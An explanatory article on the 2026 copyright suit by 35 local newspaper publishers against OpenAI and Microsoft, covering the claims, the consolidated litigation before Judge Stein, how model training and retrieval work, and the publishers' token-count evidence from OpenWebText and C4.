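# The Copyright Suit by Nearly 400 Local Newspapers Against OpenAI and Microsoft

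## Who is suing whom, and for what?

*Richner Communications v. Microsoft* is a copyright lawsuit that 35 American newspaper publishers filed against OpenAI and Microsoft on 24 June 2026. The publishers run nearly 400 local and regional news outlets in 33 states. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in its own assistant, Copilot. The publishers allege that the two companies copied hundreds of thousands of their articles without asking or paying, and used the copies to build ChatGPT and Copilot. They also allege that OpenAI removed the bylines, copyright notices and terms of use that came with the articles. The case, number 26-cv-5320, is in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court in Manhattan. The publishers are asking for a jury trial, damages, a ban on further copying,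 and the removal of their registered works from the models and training data.

These allegations come from Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026), the 55-page document that opened the case. A complaint is one side's account. It has to describe facts that would amount to a legal wrong if true, but the plaintiffs don't have to prove them until later.

Press accounts do not always match the complaint, even on the numbers. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* refers to "nearly 400 news publishers", which confuses the outlets with the 35 companies that own them. The publishers' lawyers wrote of "millions" of stolen articles in their press release, which ran as Insider NJ's *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026), but they put the figure at hundreds of thousands in the complaint.

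### The publishers and their lawyers

The largest plaintiff is The Ogden Newspapers, a family firm in Wheeling, West Virginia, with about 1,400 employees, papers in 17 states and a print circulation of about 300,000. The smallest is Rye Media Partners, which publishes The Rye Record in the suburbs north of New York City with a staff of three. Most of the others are closer in size to Rye than to Ogden. Of the 34 companies whose headcount appears in the Richner Communications complaint, half employ 51 people or fewer. CherryRoad Media runs about 102 outlets across 19 states with roughly 300 employees, about three per outlet. The Mountain Home News in Idaho has six employees and a circulation of 1,170. Some of the papers are old and well known, including the Daily Hampshire Gazette in Massachusetts, which traces its history to 1786, and The New York Amsterdam News, which has covered Black New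 York since 1909.

Some of the 35 companies are under common ownership. Newspapers of New England is the parent of three other plaintiffs, and WEHCO Newspapers is the parent of the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Five of the companies have their principal place of business in the same town, Cape Girardeau, Missouri.

The newspapers' lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general from 2022 to 2026. He founded his firm, Platkin LLP, earlier in 2026 (Wildstein, 2026, *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged copyright theft*). Of the four lawyers who appear with him, three previously worked in or for the New Jersey attorney general's office and the fourth worked in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks this kind of litigation, counts the case as the 121st lawsuit against AI companies and the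 firm's first AI copyright suit.

AI companies have paid some large papers and wire services for their content, but small papers had no part in those deals. "Right now this is a group of companies that are not at the table," Platkin said of his clients to the columnist Dudley (2026), in *Local newspapers' AI lawsuit is a righteous battle*. Zack Richner, of the Long Island family company listed first among the plaintiffs, told Dudley that the publishers are not against AI and expect it to help journalists, but object to somebody else collecting the proceeds of their work.

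### Why the case is in Manhattan

OpenAI has its main offices in San Francisco and Microsoft in Redmond, Washington, and 26 of the 35 publishers have their headquarters outside New York State. The choice of court therefore needs an explanation, which the publishers give in four paragraphs of the Richner Communications complaint.

A federal court can hear the dispute because copyright is federal law. A court in New York also needs a link between the defendants and the state to have power over them. The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft sell ChatGPT, Copilot and related services to New Yorkers, and that both companies have offices and staff in the state. The publishers must also sue in a proper federal district, a requirement called venue. Copyright plaintiffs may sue wherever a defendant "resides or may be found", and a more general rule lets any plaintiff sue where a substantial part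 of the events took place. The publishers invoke both rules. Their examples include OpenAI's 2023 deals to license its models to the Associated Press and Morgan Stanley, which both have headquarters in the district. They add that several of their own papers publish there, including The Riverdale Press in the Bronx and Our Town in Manhattan.

The newspapers' most practical argument for suing in this court is that OpenAI and Microsoft consented to it, or gave up their objections to it, in several earlier cases with similar claims, including the New York Times's 2023 suit. Consent in one lawsuit does not automatically carry over to another, but a serious fight over location looks unlikely because the older newspaper suits against the same companies are already in the same courthouse.

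### What the law protects

Copyright protects a reporter's choice and order of words, but not the facts she reports. Nobody can own the fact that a town council voted five to two to rezone a street, but a reporter's account of the vote has copyright from the moment she writes it down. That copyright normally belongs to the newspaper that employs her. With some exceptions, only the owner may copy, adapt, distribute or publicly display the article.

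OpenAI relies on the first half of that rule. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the company has argued in the New York Times case that copyright does not cover reported facts. That legal principle is uncontroversial. But the publishers allege that the companies copied whole articles, including their wording, and an article remains protected even though the facts in it are free to use.

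A copyright exists without any paperwork, but the owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement without registering it. To register a work, the owner files it with the US Copyright Office and pays a fee.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) provides another basis for suing, one that does not require registration. Section 1202 covers copyright management information, meaning the title, byline, owner's name, copyright notice and terms of use that accompany a work. It prohibits anyone from knowingly removing that information if they know, or have reason to know, that the removal will help or hide an infringement.

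The main defence to a claim of infringement is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges decide whether it applies by weighing four factors in the statute, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

### Eleven defendants and three counts

The publishers are suing Microsoft and ten OpenAI entities, which include both older entities and new ones from a restructuring that OpenAI announced in October 2025. OpenAI's original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit). The foundation still controls the business.

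Not every publisher sues every defendant, and the claims depend on copyright registration. Only five of the 35 companies ("the five registered publishers") sue for copyright infringement itself, over works they have registered. They are Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Inc.; Concord Publishing House; H.S. Gere & Sons; The New Mexican Inc.; and Newspapers of New Hampshire.

| Count | Claim | Who sues | Whom they sue |
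|---|---|---|---|
| I | Direct copyright infringement | The five registered publishers | Microsoft and all the OpenAI entities |
| II | Vicarious copyright infringement | The five registered publishers | Microsoft and OpenAI parent and holding entities |
| III | Removal of copyright management information (DMCA, section 1202) | All 35 publishers | The OpenAI entities only |

Direct infringement means copying, distributing or displaying a protected work without permission. A defendant is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it could have controlled the infringement and profited from it. Count II thus extends the suit from the OpenAI companies that allegedly did the copying to those that owned or directed them, and to Microsoft.

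Count II is drafted a little carelessly. Its heading names "OpenAI Global PBC", which is not in the list of defendants and is presumably a mistake for OpenAI Group PBC. Two of the entities in the heading are also missing from the paragraph alleging vicarious liability. The plaintiffs could fix both errors in an amended complaint.

Much of the press coverage has blurred these distinctions. Courthouse News' *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement* described "three separate counts of copyright infringement", and TheWrap reported that both companies faced all three. The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright* repeated the phrase, although it also explained the DMCA claim separately. Wildstein correctly reported on the evening of the filing that the removal claim was against OpenAI alone.

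Thirty of the 35 publishers make no claim of copyright infringement and no claim of any kind against Microsoft. They include Ogden and Richner Communications, even though the case is named *Richner Communications v. Microsoft*. At the end of the complaint, the publishers demand judgment for all of them "against each Defendant", but a court can grant a plaintiff relief only on a claim which that plaintiff has brought.

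### How a model learns from an article

ChatGPT and Copilot run on large language models, programs that produce text by calculating which words are likely to come next. According to the publishers' complaint in the Richner Communications case, OpenAI begins making a model by using software to gather text from across the web, including news sites, and store it in enormous datasets. At this stage, a copy of an article is an ordinary file on a company's computers.

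Training comes next. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts a token it has not been shown. In OpenAI's GPT models, this is the next token in the sequence. If a reporter's sentence begins "The council voted to approve the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one to "budget" and a tiny one to "giraffe". The training program then compares the prediction with the reporter's actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that this word would get a higher probability next time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Further rounds of training, called fine-tuning, use selected material or human feedback to shape the model's answers.

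A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with no folder of articles inside. For most text, the parameters reflect general patterns of language and fact. But sometimes a model retains a passage so closely that the right prompt will make it reproduce the passage nearly word for word, which researchers call memorization. The publishers argue that memorization shows the parameters "encode retrievable copies" of many training works, and that the model is therefore itself an unlawful copy. Memorization varies from text to text, so a model that can recite one newspaper's article may be unable to recite another's, even if it trained on both.

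Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question. The system searches the web or an index of it, fetches pages that look relevant, and gives their text to the model to use in its answer, without changing the model's parameters. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, and the publishers say that ChatGPT Search, Deep Research and Copilot all use it. It lets a model whose training ended months ago summarise this morning's newspaper report of last night's school board meeting, and the reader may never visit the newspaper's site.

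For the lawsuit the difference matters because each stage involves its own alleged act of copying. In Count I the five registered publishers claim infringement at several points:

- when the companies built the training datasets, by scraping the newspapers' sites and by taking text from datasets that others had compiled;
- when they stored and processed those datasets on Microsoft's supercomputing platform to train the models;
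- when they kept and reproduced models that had memorized articles;
- when ChatGPT or Copilot gave users text copied or derived from the articles, for which the publishers hold OpenAI and Microsoft respectively responsible.

A court could find one of these acts lawful and another unlawful. For example, it might rule that training is fair use but that an answer reprinting most of a news story infringes copyright.

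### What the companies have said

Neither company commented on the day after the filing, Courthouse News reported. Within about a week, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company trains its models on public data on the internet and that fair use covers the practice, according to *More Than 400 U.S. Local Newspapers Join Joint Legal Action* (2026), from the Korean outlet Financial News. This is OpenAI's standard answer, and its statement about the New York Times case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, uses almost the same wording: "Our models are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use."

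As a legal defense, that answer depends on fair use. A newspaper that lets anyone read an article for free still owns it, so being "publicly available" does not remove an article's copyright. The publishers also dispute that description, alleging that the companies' crawlers took articles from behind paywalls. In the remarks that Financial News reported, Pusateri did not address the removal of bylines and notices, which is the only claim that thirty of the publishers bring.

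In a statement for Dudley's 10 July column, Microsoft said it believes the claims "lack merit" and will defend itself vigorously. It added that AI tools "are not a substitute" for the role of journalists and local news organizations. That last point is close to a legal argument, because a copy that does not replace the original in the market is easier to defend as fair use.

Microsoft also said that the claims mirror allegations from earlier litigation. The publishers likewise write in the Richner Communications complaint that other news companies have already brought "these same claims" against the same defendants, and that those cases "have survived motions to dismiss largely intact", meaning that judges let most of the claims proceed.

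## How does the suit relate to the earlier newspaper cases, and where does it stand?

The publishers are right that other news companies had already brought all three of their claims. Calling the earlier cases "largely intact" is generous, because most of the older suits' several other claims are now gone, and a judge threw out one of the five earlier cases that the Richner Communications complaint cites. By June 2026 the leading case, brought by the New York Times, was two and a half years old and approaching summary judgment (a ruling by the judge without a trial), while the local papers were just starting.

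### Who sued before, and who has sued since

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Its claims included copyright infringement, unfair competition and trademark dilution, and it asked for billions of dollars, according to a case summary by the law firm McKool Smith. The two sides had been in talks, and OpenAI says it found out about the suit by reading the Times.

Two much narrower suits followed in February 2024, one from the websites Raw Story and AlterNet and the other from The Intercept. Both alleged the removal of copyright management information, not copyright infringement. That is also the only claim that 30 of the 35 publishers make in the local newspapers' suit. A judge dismissed the Raw Story case that November because, in OpenAI's summary, the plaintiffs had not shown real, specific harm. McKool Smith later reported that the court had refused to let them file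 an amended complaint, leaving only an appeal. The Intercept's case survived and has reached summary judgment.

On 30 April 2024, eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, including the New York Daily News, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Axios reported in *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024) that the New York Times had until then been the only major newspaper to sue an AI company over copyright, while the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Axel Springer had signed paid deals instead. In September 2024 the court joined the Daily News case to the Times case. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the nonprofit behind Mother Jones, also sued in 2024.

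Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other websites, sued in 2025. On 26 November that year, nine more newspapers, including the Boston Herald, the Hartford Courant and the San Diego Union-Tribune, filed *California Newspapers Partnership v. Microsoft* in Manhattan. They asked for more than $10 billion, according to Infrastructure Brief's *Nine U.S. papers sue OpenAI, Microsoft*. The 35 publishers sued later, and most of their papers are far smaller than any in the earlier suits.

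Other newspapers have sued since. The Seattle Times and Newsday filed on 4 September 2026 through a different law firm, Klaris Law, naming Microsoft and nine OpenAI entities. The Seattle Times is the daily paper of Microsoft's home region, as Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Seattle Times sues Microsoft and OpenAI*. On 2 October Emmerich Newspapers, a Mississippi chain, sued in its home state together with a California paper and four regional publishing companies. They make infringement claims and a removal claim against OpenAI, the same broad combination as in the Richner case. Both complaints also accuse the companies of "systematic and willful theft" in almost the same sentence, judging by the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Papers Over ChatGPT* (2026), so the Emmerich complaint either borrows from the Richner one or shares a source with it. A second newspaper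 company, Boone Newsmedia, has sued in the same Mississippi district, and USA Today also sued that autumn.

Newspapers have a reason to keep filing even though a ruling on the main defence is so close. A copyright owner has only three years to sue, so a paper that waited to see how the Times did could miss the deadline.

### Twelve cases before one judge

Multidistrict litigation (MDL) puts similar federal lawsuits from around the country before a single judge until they are ready for trial. That judge supervises discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and can decide motions that end a case. If a case from another district still needs a trial, it normally goes back to the court it came from.

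OpenAI, which faced eight suits in Manhattan and four in northern California, asked for this MDL and wanted all twelve cases in California. The plaintiffs included novelists and a YouTube creator as well as news organisations, and nearly all who responded opposed the request. They said book authors were complaining mainly about training, whereas newspapers also objected to ChatGPT's answers, which the newspapers said repeated their articles or summarised them in detail. They also argued that the cases were too far along to reorganise. As a fallback, the news organisations proposed a New York MDL for their own cases, but those cases were already in the same district, and an MDL requires cases from more than one.

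In its *Transfer Order* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, agreed with OpenAI that one judge should handle the cases but sent them to Manhattan. The panel reasoned that every case would involve the same large body of evidence about how the companies trained their models. OpenAI and Microsoft had already handed over petabytes of training data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Lawyers had taken only four depositions, which are sworn interviews with witnesses, and would need at least forty more in the authors' cases alone. If the cases stayed separate, the same engineers might have to answer the same questions several times.

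The order, dated 3 April 2025, assigned the cases to Judge Sidney Stein, who already had six of the eight New York suits. This was a mixed victory for OpenAI because Stein had ruled against the company on important points, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025).

New cases can be added to an MDL after it begins. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the panel has conditionally transferred the Emmerich case from Mississippi to Stein. A suit filed in Manhattan doesn't need a transfer, and Stein was issuing orders in the California Newspapers case about two weeks after the nine papers filed it. So the 35 publishers gave up little by suing far from home. If Ogden had sued in West Virginia, or the Santa Fe New Mexican in New Mexico, the panel would probably have sent the case to Manhattan anyway.

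The local newspapers benefit from suing late because earlier plaintiffs have already done the expensive work. Those plaintiffs spent years getting access to OpenAI's training data, and they fought for and obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identifying details removed. Much of that evidence concerns how OpenAI collected and processed text in general, so it would be as relevant to the McCook Gazette in Nebraska as to the Times. The Gazette would still need evidence about its own articles, and the court would have to let its lawyers see the material.

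The drawback is that the publishers lack influence over the older cases. The deadline for factual discovery in those cases was 27 February 2026, four months before the publishers sued, and they have no part in the summary judgment motions. A defeat for the Times would not legally bind them, because they are not a party to its case, but in practice the same judge would be applying the same statute to the same models. The publishers would need to show that something about local news made a difference, such as a separate market for licensing it. A defeat for OpenAI would help the publishers more than a victory would help OpenAI, because American courts sometimes stop a defendant from reopening an issue that it has fully litigated and lost, even against a new opponent. But judges have discretion over this and may refuse to help plaintiffs who could easily have joined the earlier case.

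### What the publishers repeat and what they leave out

The Times and the Daily News group began with longer lists of claims.

| Claim | The 35 publishers | New York Times | Daily News group | What happened in the older news suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Yes (five publishers) | Yes | Yes | Stein let it proceed |
| Vicarious infringement | Yes (five publishers) | Yes | Yes | Stein has not dismissed it |
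| Removal of copyright management information | Yes (all 35, against OpenAI only) | Yes | Yes | Stein dismissed parts of it in April 2025 |
| Contributory infringement | No | Yes | Yes | Plaintiffs gave up the claim based on users' infringement; Stein barred its return in August 2026 |
| Trademark dilution | No | Yes (federal law) | Yes (federal and state law) | Plaintiffs gave it up; Stein barred its return in August 2026 |
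| Misappropriation | No | Yes | Yes | Stein dismissed it in April 2025 |
| Circumvention of access controls | No | No | No | Ziff Davis brought it; Stein dismissed it in December 2025 |

The publishers left out the four claims in the table that had failed elsewhere or were about to, which makes their case simpler than the Times's was at the start. They took more of a risk with the removal claim, which all 35 bring even though Stein had dismissed parts of it and the Raw Story case had failed on it. They also repeat the theory that ChatGPT removes copyright information in its answers. Stein rejected that theory when the Times raised it, according to Ground News's summary of press coverage (*Judge doesn't buy OpenAI argument NYT's own reporting weakens copyright suit*).

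IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the Times's claims of direct infringement that reached back more than three years. Those claims are the most similar to Count I of the local newspapers' suit, so their survival tells us something useful about that suit. But Stein has not yet decided whether fair use excuses the copying.

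#### Misappropriation

Misappropriation is a state-law claim about free-riding, in which a business takes and sells news that a competitor paid to gather. It would have appealed to small newspapers because it needs no copyright registration and addresses their main complaint, that others profit from their reporting.

Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect the same rights. Courts make a narrow exception when a competitor takes fresh news and passes it off as its own work. Stein ruled in April 2025 that the newspapers had not met that test because they had not plausibly alleged that the companies used the news without attribution, according to the same summary on Ground News. He later dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment, a state-law demand that OpenAI give up what it had gained from the articles, because the Copyright Act also overrode that claim, as Bloomberg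 Law reported in *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

After those two rulings, the 35 publishers had little reason to try either claim again. They still devote a whole part of the complaint to alleging that OpenAI and Microsoft are enriching themselves at the newspapers' expense, but they do so to support their copyright claims.

#### Contributory infringement and trademark dilution

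Contributory infringement is liability for helping someone else to infringe. The Times and the Daily News group argued that ChatGPT's users infringed by getting it to produce newspaper text, and that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to this. Stein let the claim go ahead in April 2025, and in December he let Ziff Davis make a similar one. Under the standard he used, it was enough that OpenAI knew, or should have known, what users were doing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) warned at the time that this standard might not last, because the Supreme Court was about to rule on the same question in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about whether an internet provider is liable for its customers' music piracy.

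The warning proved sound, because the Supreme Court's decision in the first half of 2026 required a kind of intent that the newspapers would have struggled to prove. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim, and the Times dropped it, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). That report is dated 25 June, the day after the 35 publishers filed a complaint without such a claim.

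Trademark dilution is the weakening of a famous name, for example by attaching it to shoddy goods. The Times complained that the models damaged its reputation by inventing false information and attributing it to the paper. Federal law protects a name from dilution only if the general public across the country recognises it. The New York Times could make a serious argument that its name qualifies, but the Fort Scott Tribune, which shares a circulation in the low thousands with its sister paper, could not. The larger papers eventually abandoned this claim too.

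Stein formally disposed of both claims in two orders of 6 August 2026. OpenAI lists them on its page about the Times's lawsuit with the comment that the court "once again dismissed claims", which kept "proving not to hold up under scrutiny". This is misleading about who did what. The newspapers had already agreed to drop the claims, and Stein denied OpenAI's own motion as moot, meaning that there was nothing left to decide. The text of the orders, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), shows what he did:

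- He dismissed "with prejudice" the contributory claims based on users' infringement, against both OpenAI and Microsoft, along with the trademark dilution claims. The Times and the Daily News group therefore cannot bring them again.
- He refused to let those newspapers add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft.
- He dismissed Ziff Davis's versions in the same way, except where they concerned newer models, including o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. He had already paused that part of the case, and Ziff Davis may revive those claims later.

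The only real defeat here for the Times and the Daily News group was the refusal to allow new theories. They had wanted to allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models, but Stein found that they had not justified raising this allegation so late (Whitford, 2026, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*).

Timing matters less for the 35 publishers because their case is new, and plaintiffs can usually amend a complaint fairly freely early on. They could in principle try the theory that came too late for the Times, at least on behalf of the five registered publishers, but they would still have to meet the Supreme Court's new standard.

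#### Circumvention

The suit's most surprising omission is a circumvention claim. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a film. Publishers that never registered their articles could sue under this section, as they could under the DMCA's separate ban on removing copyright information.

Ziff Davis tried to use section 1201 against OpenAI's web crawlers. Its argument depended on robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. Stein dismissed the claim in his *Opinion & Order* of 15 December 2025. Under the statute, an access control must require the visitor to do something, such as enter information or go through a process the owner has authorised, before the work becomes available. A robots.txt file doesn't do this, because crawlers can ignore it and download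 the pages anyway. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that Stein also refused Ziff Davis's later request to add a reworked circumvention claim.

A paywall that requires a subscriber's password before the site sends an article looks much more like the kind of barrier the statute describes. In the Richner Communications complaint, the publishers allege copying from "behind paywalls and other access restrictions." They also point out that Newspaper, a program they say OpenAI used to extract text from web pages, advertised "avoiding IP blocks" as a feature. (An IP block is a website's refusal to serve requests from a particular internet address.) Yet they make no claim under section 1201.

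They don't explain why. They may not yet be able to say how a crawler got past any particular paywall. Many news sites send the full article to the reader's browser and then cover it with a request to subscribe, so software that reads only the underlying text may never be blocked. Other sites allow a few free articles a month. A publisher would need to know which system its site used on the day of the copying and what the crawler did there, and the best evidence may be in OpenAI's records. If discovery produces it, the publishers could ask to add the claim. For now, the paywall allegation helps them portray the copying as deliberate, but no count depends on it.

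### Will the case have to wait?

On 29 June 2026, five days after the publishers sued, a federal judge in New York ordered them to explain why their case should not be stayed, or paused, until the summary judgment motions in the MDL were resolved (*Judge: Publishers Must Explain Why AI Copyright Suit Should Not Be Stayed*, Mealey's, 2026). This order to show cause signals that the judge is inclined to stay the case, but it does not itself impose a stay, and the publishers can argue against one.

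The press has not reported an answer from the publishers or a ruling, so that order alone does not show that the case has been stayed. A stay is still the most likely result, because other late-filed suits have been stayed.

The closest comparison is the California Newspapers case. Stein's one-page *Order* (2025), issued on 11 December, gave the nine papers eleven days to say why their suit should not wait for summary judgment in four older suits, brought by the Times, the Daily News group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits* (2025) reports that within about a week the nine papers had agreed to a stay, as had U.S. News & World Report in its own suit.

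Encyclopaedia Britannica and the entertainment data company Gracenote reached similar agreements with the defendants in their cases, and Stein approved them on 21 April 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* reports that Britannica's agreement stops all proceedings and deadlines until Stein rules on summary judgment in the active cases. Within 30 days of the ruling, the two sides must jointly propose to him how to continue. Either side can ask to end the stay sooner if it has a good reason.

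Terms like these would appeal to the 35 publishers in some ways. Discovery against two of the richest companies in the world is expensive, and most of the publishers are small. A stay would keep their claims on file while larger companies paid for the argument over fair use. But the publishers say the copying is still taking readers and revenue from them, and they couldn't get the order they want to stop it while the case was paused. A small paper could also close before its case resumed.

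How long a stay would last depends on the older cases. OpenAI, Microsoft and five news plaintiffs all filed for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The fifth plaintiff, Ziff Davis, was not on Stein's December list. OpenAI tried to pause Ziff Davis's case early in 2026, arguing that the publisher was behind in discovery, but it caught up. On 23 October the five plaintiffs filed a 76-page brief opposing the companies' motions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

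The arguments are not quite complete. Stein gave the news plaintiffs until 25 November to seek summary judgment against OpenAI on two more theories, one about the text ChatGPT produces and the other about grounding, or retrieval. If they did, OpenAI's opposition is due on 11 December and the last reply on 18 December, according to the schedule that ChatGPT Is Eating the World published. More than 50 outside groups and individuals have also asked to submit briefs. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, and the losing side could appeal.

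Even then, the ruling might not settle everything in the Richner case. The active part of Ziff Davis's suit excludes OpenAI's more recent models, from o1 to GPT-5, whereas the 35 publishers allege that the companies' violations "continue to this day". The two sides could still dispute newer models and articles after Stein rules on the older ones.

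## What do the publishers say was copied, and how do they know?

The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied hundreds of thousands of their articles. They have not seen OpenAI's training data, so a consultant employed by their lawyers searched two public collections of web text that resemble OpenAI's and found well over 100 million tokens from the newspapers' websites. This is good evidence that OpenAI trained its early models on articles from the larger chains. It is weaker evidence about the smallest papers and newer models, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT or Copilot ever repeated a local newspaper's article to a user.

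### The alleged route from website to answer

In the Richner Communications complaint, the publishers allege that the companies "systematically and secretly crawled" their websites. But by the publishers' own account, OpenAI got web text in two main ways, and only one required it to visit a newspaper's site. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI built a private dataset called WebText by downloading pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, it also used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages going back to 2008. A nonprofit of the same name runs that archive, so the nonprofit's crawler visited the newspapers' sites and OpenAI copied the result. OpenAI would have made a copy either way, but "secretly crawled" poorly describes downloading a public archive.

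OpenAI then allegedly ran the text through software that dropped the bylines and copyright notices and stored it on computers that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. The publishers also believe that OpenAI kept the extracted articles as a backup. They make this and many other allegations "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet confirm.

The publishers say the companies ran hundreds of thousands of their works through the models "repeatedly" during training. For GPT-3 that is only partly right, judging by the figures OpenAI's own researchers published in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). Their filtered version of Common Crawl had 410 billion tokens, and training covered only about 44% of it, so most of those pages were used once or not at all. Training went through WebText2, an enlarged version of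 WebText, almost three times. Articles that a few Reddit users had liked were therefore used far more often than articles that were merely on the web.

The publishers allege that in the last stage of copying, ChatGPT or Copilot reproduces for users newspaper text that the model memorized or the system retrieved from the web.

### What the consultant counted

The consultant first searched OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText by Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen. The publishers say it contains "millions of tokens" of their text. Their table lists 21 of the 35 companies, and the rows add up to 3,380,157 tokens.

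The publishers' second search covered C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", a cleaned English subset of one Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. They put the total there at "more than 115 million" tokens. The 33 rows of their table add up to 129,214,914, which is consistent with that wording, but the publishers don't explain the gap. The table may count the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette twice, because its parent company has its own row, but that would explain only about 2 million tokens of the difference.

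Every plaintiff that publishes newspapers directly appears in at least one table. The two companies missing from the C4 table are Casa Grande Valley Newspapers, which is in the OpenWebText table, and Newspapers of New England, a parent company whose three subsidiaries have their own rows.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4 has 156 billion tokens in 365 million pages, or about 427 tokens a page. If the newspapers' pages were of average length, their tokens in C4 came from roughly 300,000 pages.

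| Publisher | Tokens in OpenWebText | Tokens in C4 | Rough number of pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ogden Newspapers | Not listed | 71,039,148 | 166,000 |
| CherryRoad Media | 550,205 | 15,854,582 | 37,000 |
| AIM Media Midwest | 158,658 | 15,119,562 | 35,000 |
| Richner Communications | Not listed | 2,963,190 | 7,000 |
| The New York Amsterdam News | 706,403 | 653,629 | 1,500 |
| Rye Media Partners | Not listed | 118,855 | 280 |
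| AIM Media Indiana | 891,256 | 1,487 | 3 or 4 |
| The New Mexican | 14,848 | 334 | Less than 1 |
| All publishers listed | 3,380,157 | 129,214,914 | 302,000 |

Ogden accounts for 55% of the C4 total, and the top three chains together account for 79%. North Country This Week, in the middle of the ranking, has about 508,000 tokens, or roughly 1,200 pages. The New Mexican, which has 150 employees and a newspaper founded in 1849, ranks last with 334 tokens, about the length of one short article.

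Converting tokens to pages requires a different ratio for OpenWebText because its pages tend to be longer. The original WebText had roughly 8 million pages, according to *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), and *BLiMP* (2019) estimates that it had about 8 billion tokens, or about 1,000 a page. At that ratio, the 21 publishers together have about 3,400 pages in OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) ranked the dataset's sources and found about 88,000 pages from The New York Times.

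These conversions are rough. If the newspapers' pages in C4 were twice the average length, there would be about 150,000 of them, which would still just about fit the publishers' phrase "hundreds of thousands". A bigger problem is that a page on a newspaper's website is not always an article the newspaper owns. It might be an Associated Press story, a syndicated column or a list of weekend events. The publishers don't name the consultant, explain how he or she counted tokens, or say whether he or she removed such pages. They attach a breakdown by web address and sample articles from the Long Island Herald and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette as they appear in C4.

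The newspapers' share of C4 is also tiny, about one token in 1,200. That makes it hard to accept their claim that their journalism was "essential" to the companies' growth. It doesn't weaken their copyright claims much, though, because copying a whole article can infringe its copyright no matter how much else a company copies.

### How well do the stand-ins match OpenAI's data?

Neither dataset belongs to OpenAI, so the publishers are asking the court to infer that what is in the public version was also in the private one.

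The inference is fairly strong for WebText because OpenAI chose the pages by a simple public rule. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI took links from Reddit, up to December 2017, that had at least three "karma", a score based on users' votes. Outsiders could apply that rule to the same links, but they would not have got exactly the same pages, because some had changed or gone offline by then and OpenAI did its own cleaning. The publishers describe WebText as the text of 45 million links, but the final dataset had only about 8 million pages, so a linked page was not necessarily included.

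This matters more for newspapers with small counts. AIM Media Indiana has roughly 900 pages in OpenWebText, so WebText almost certainly had some of them. The McCook Gazette's publisher has only 484 tokens, probably from a single article, which could easily be missing from WebText. Any article that was in WebText was probably in GPT-3's training data too, because WebText2 kept the old links and added ten more months of them.

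C4 is a less exact substitute. Google researchers made it for their own language model and released it publicly, as described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). OpenAI used 41 portions of the same archive, from crawls between 2016 and 2019, so it could have picked up many local articles missing from the April 2019 snapshot used for C4.

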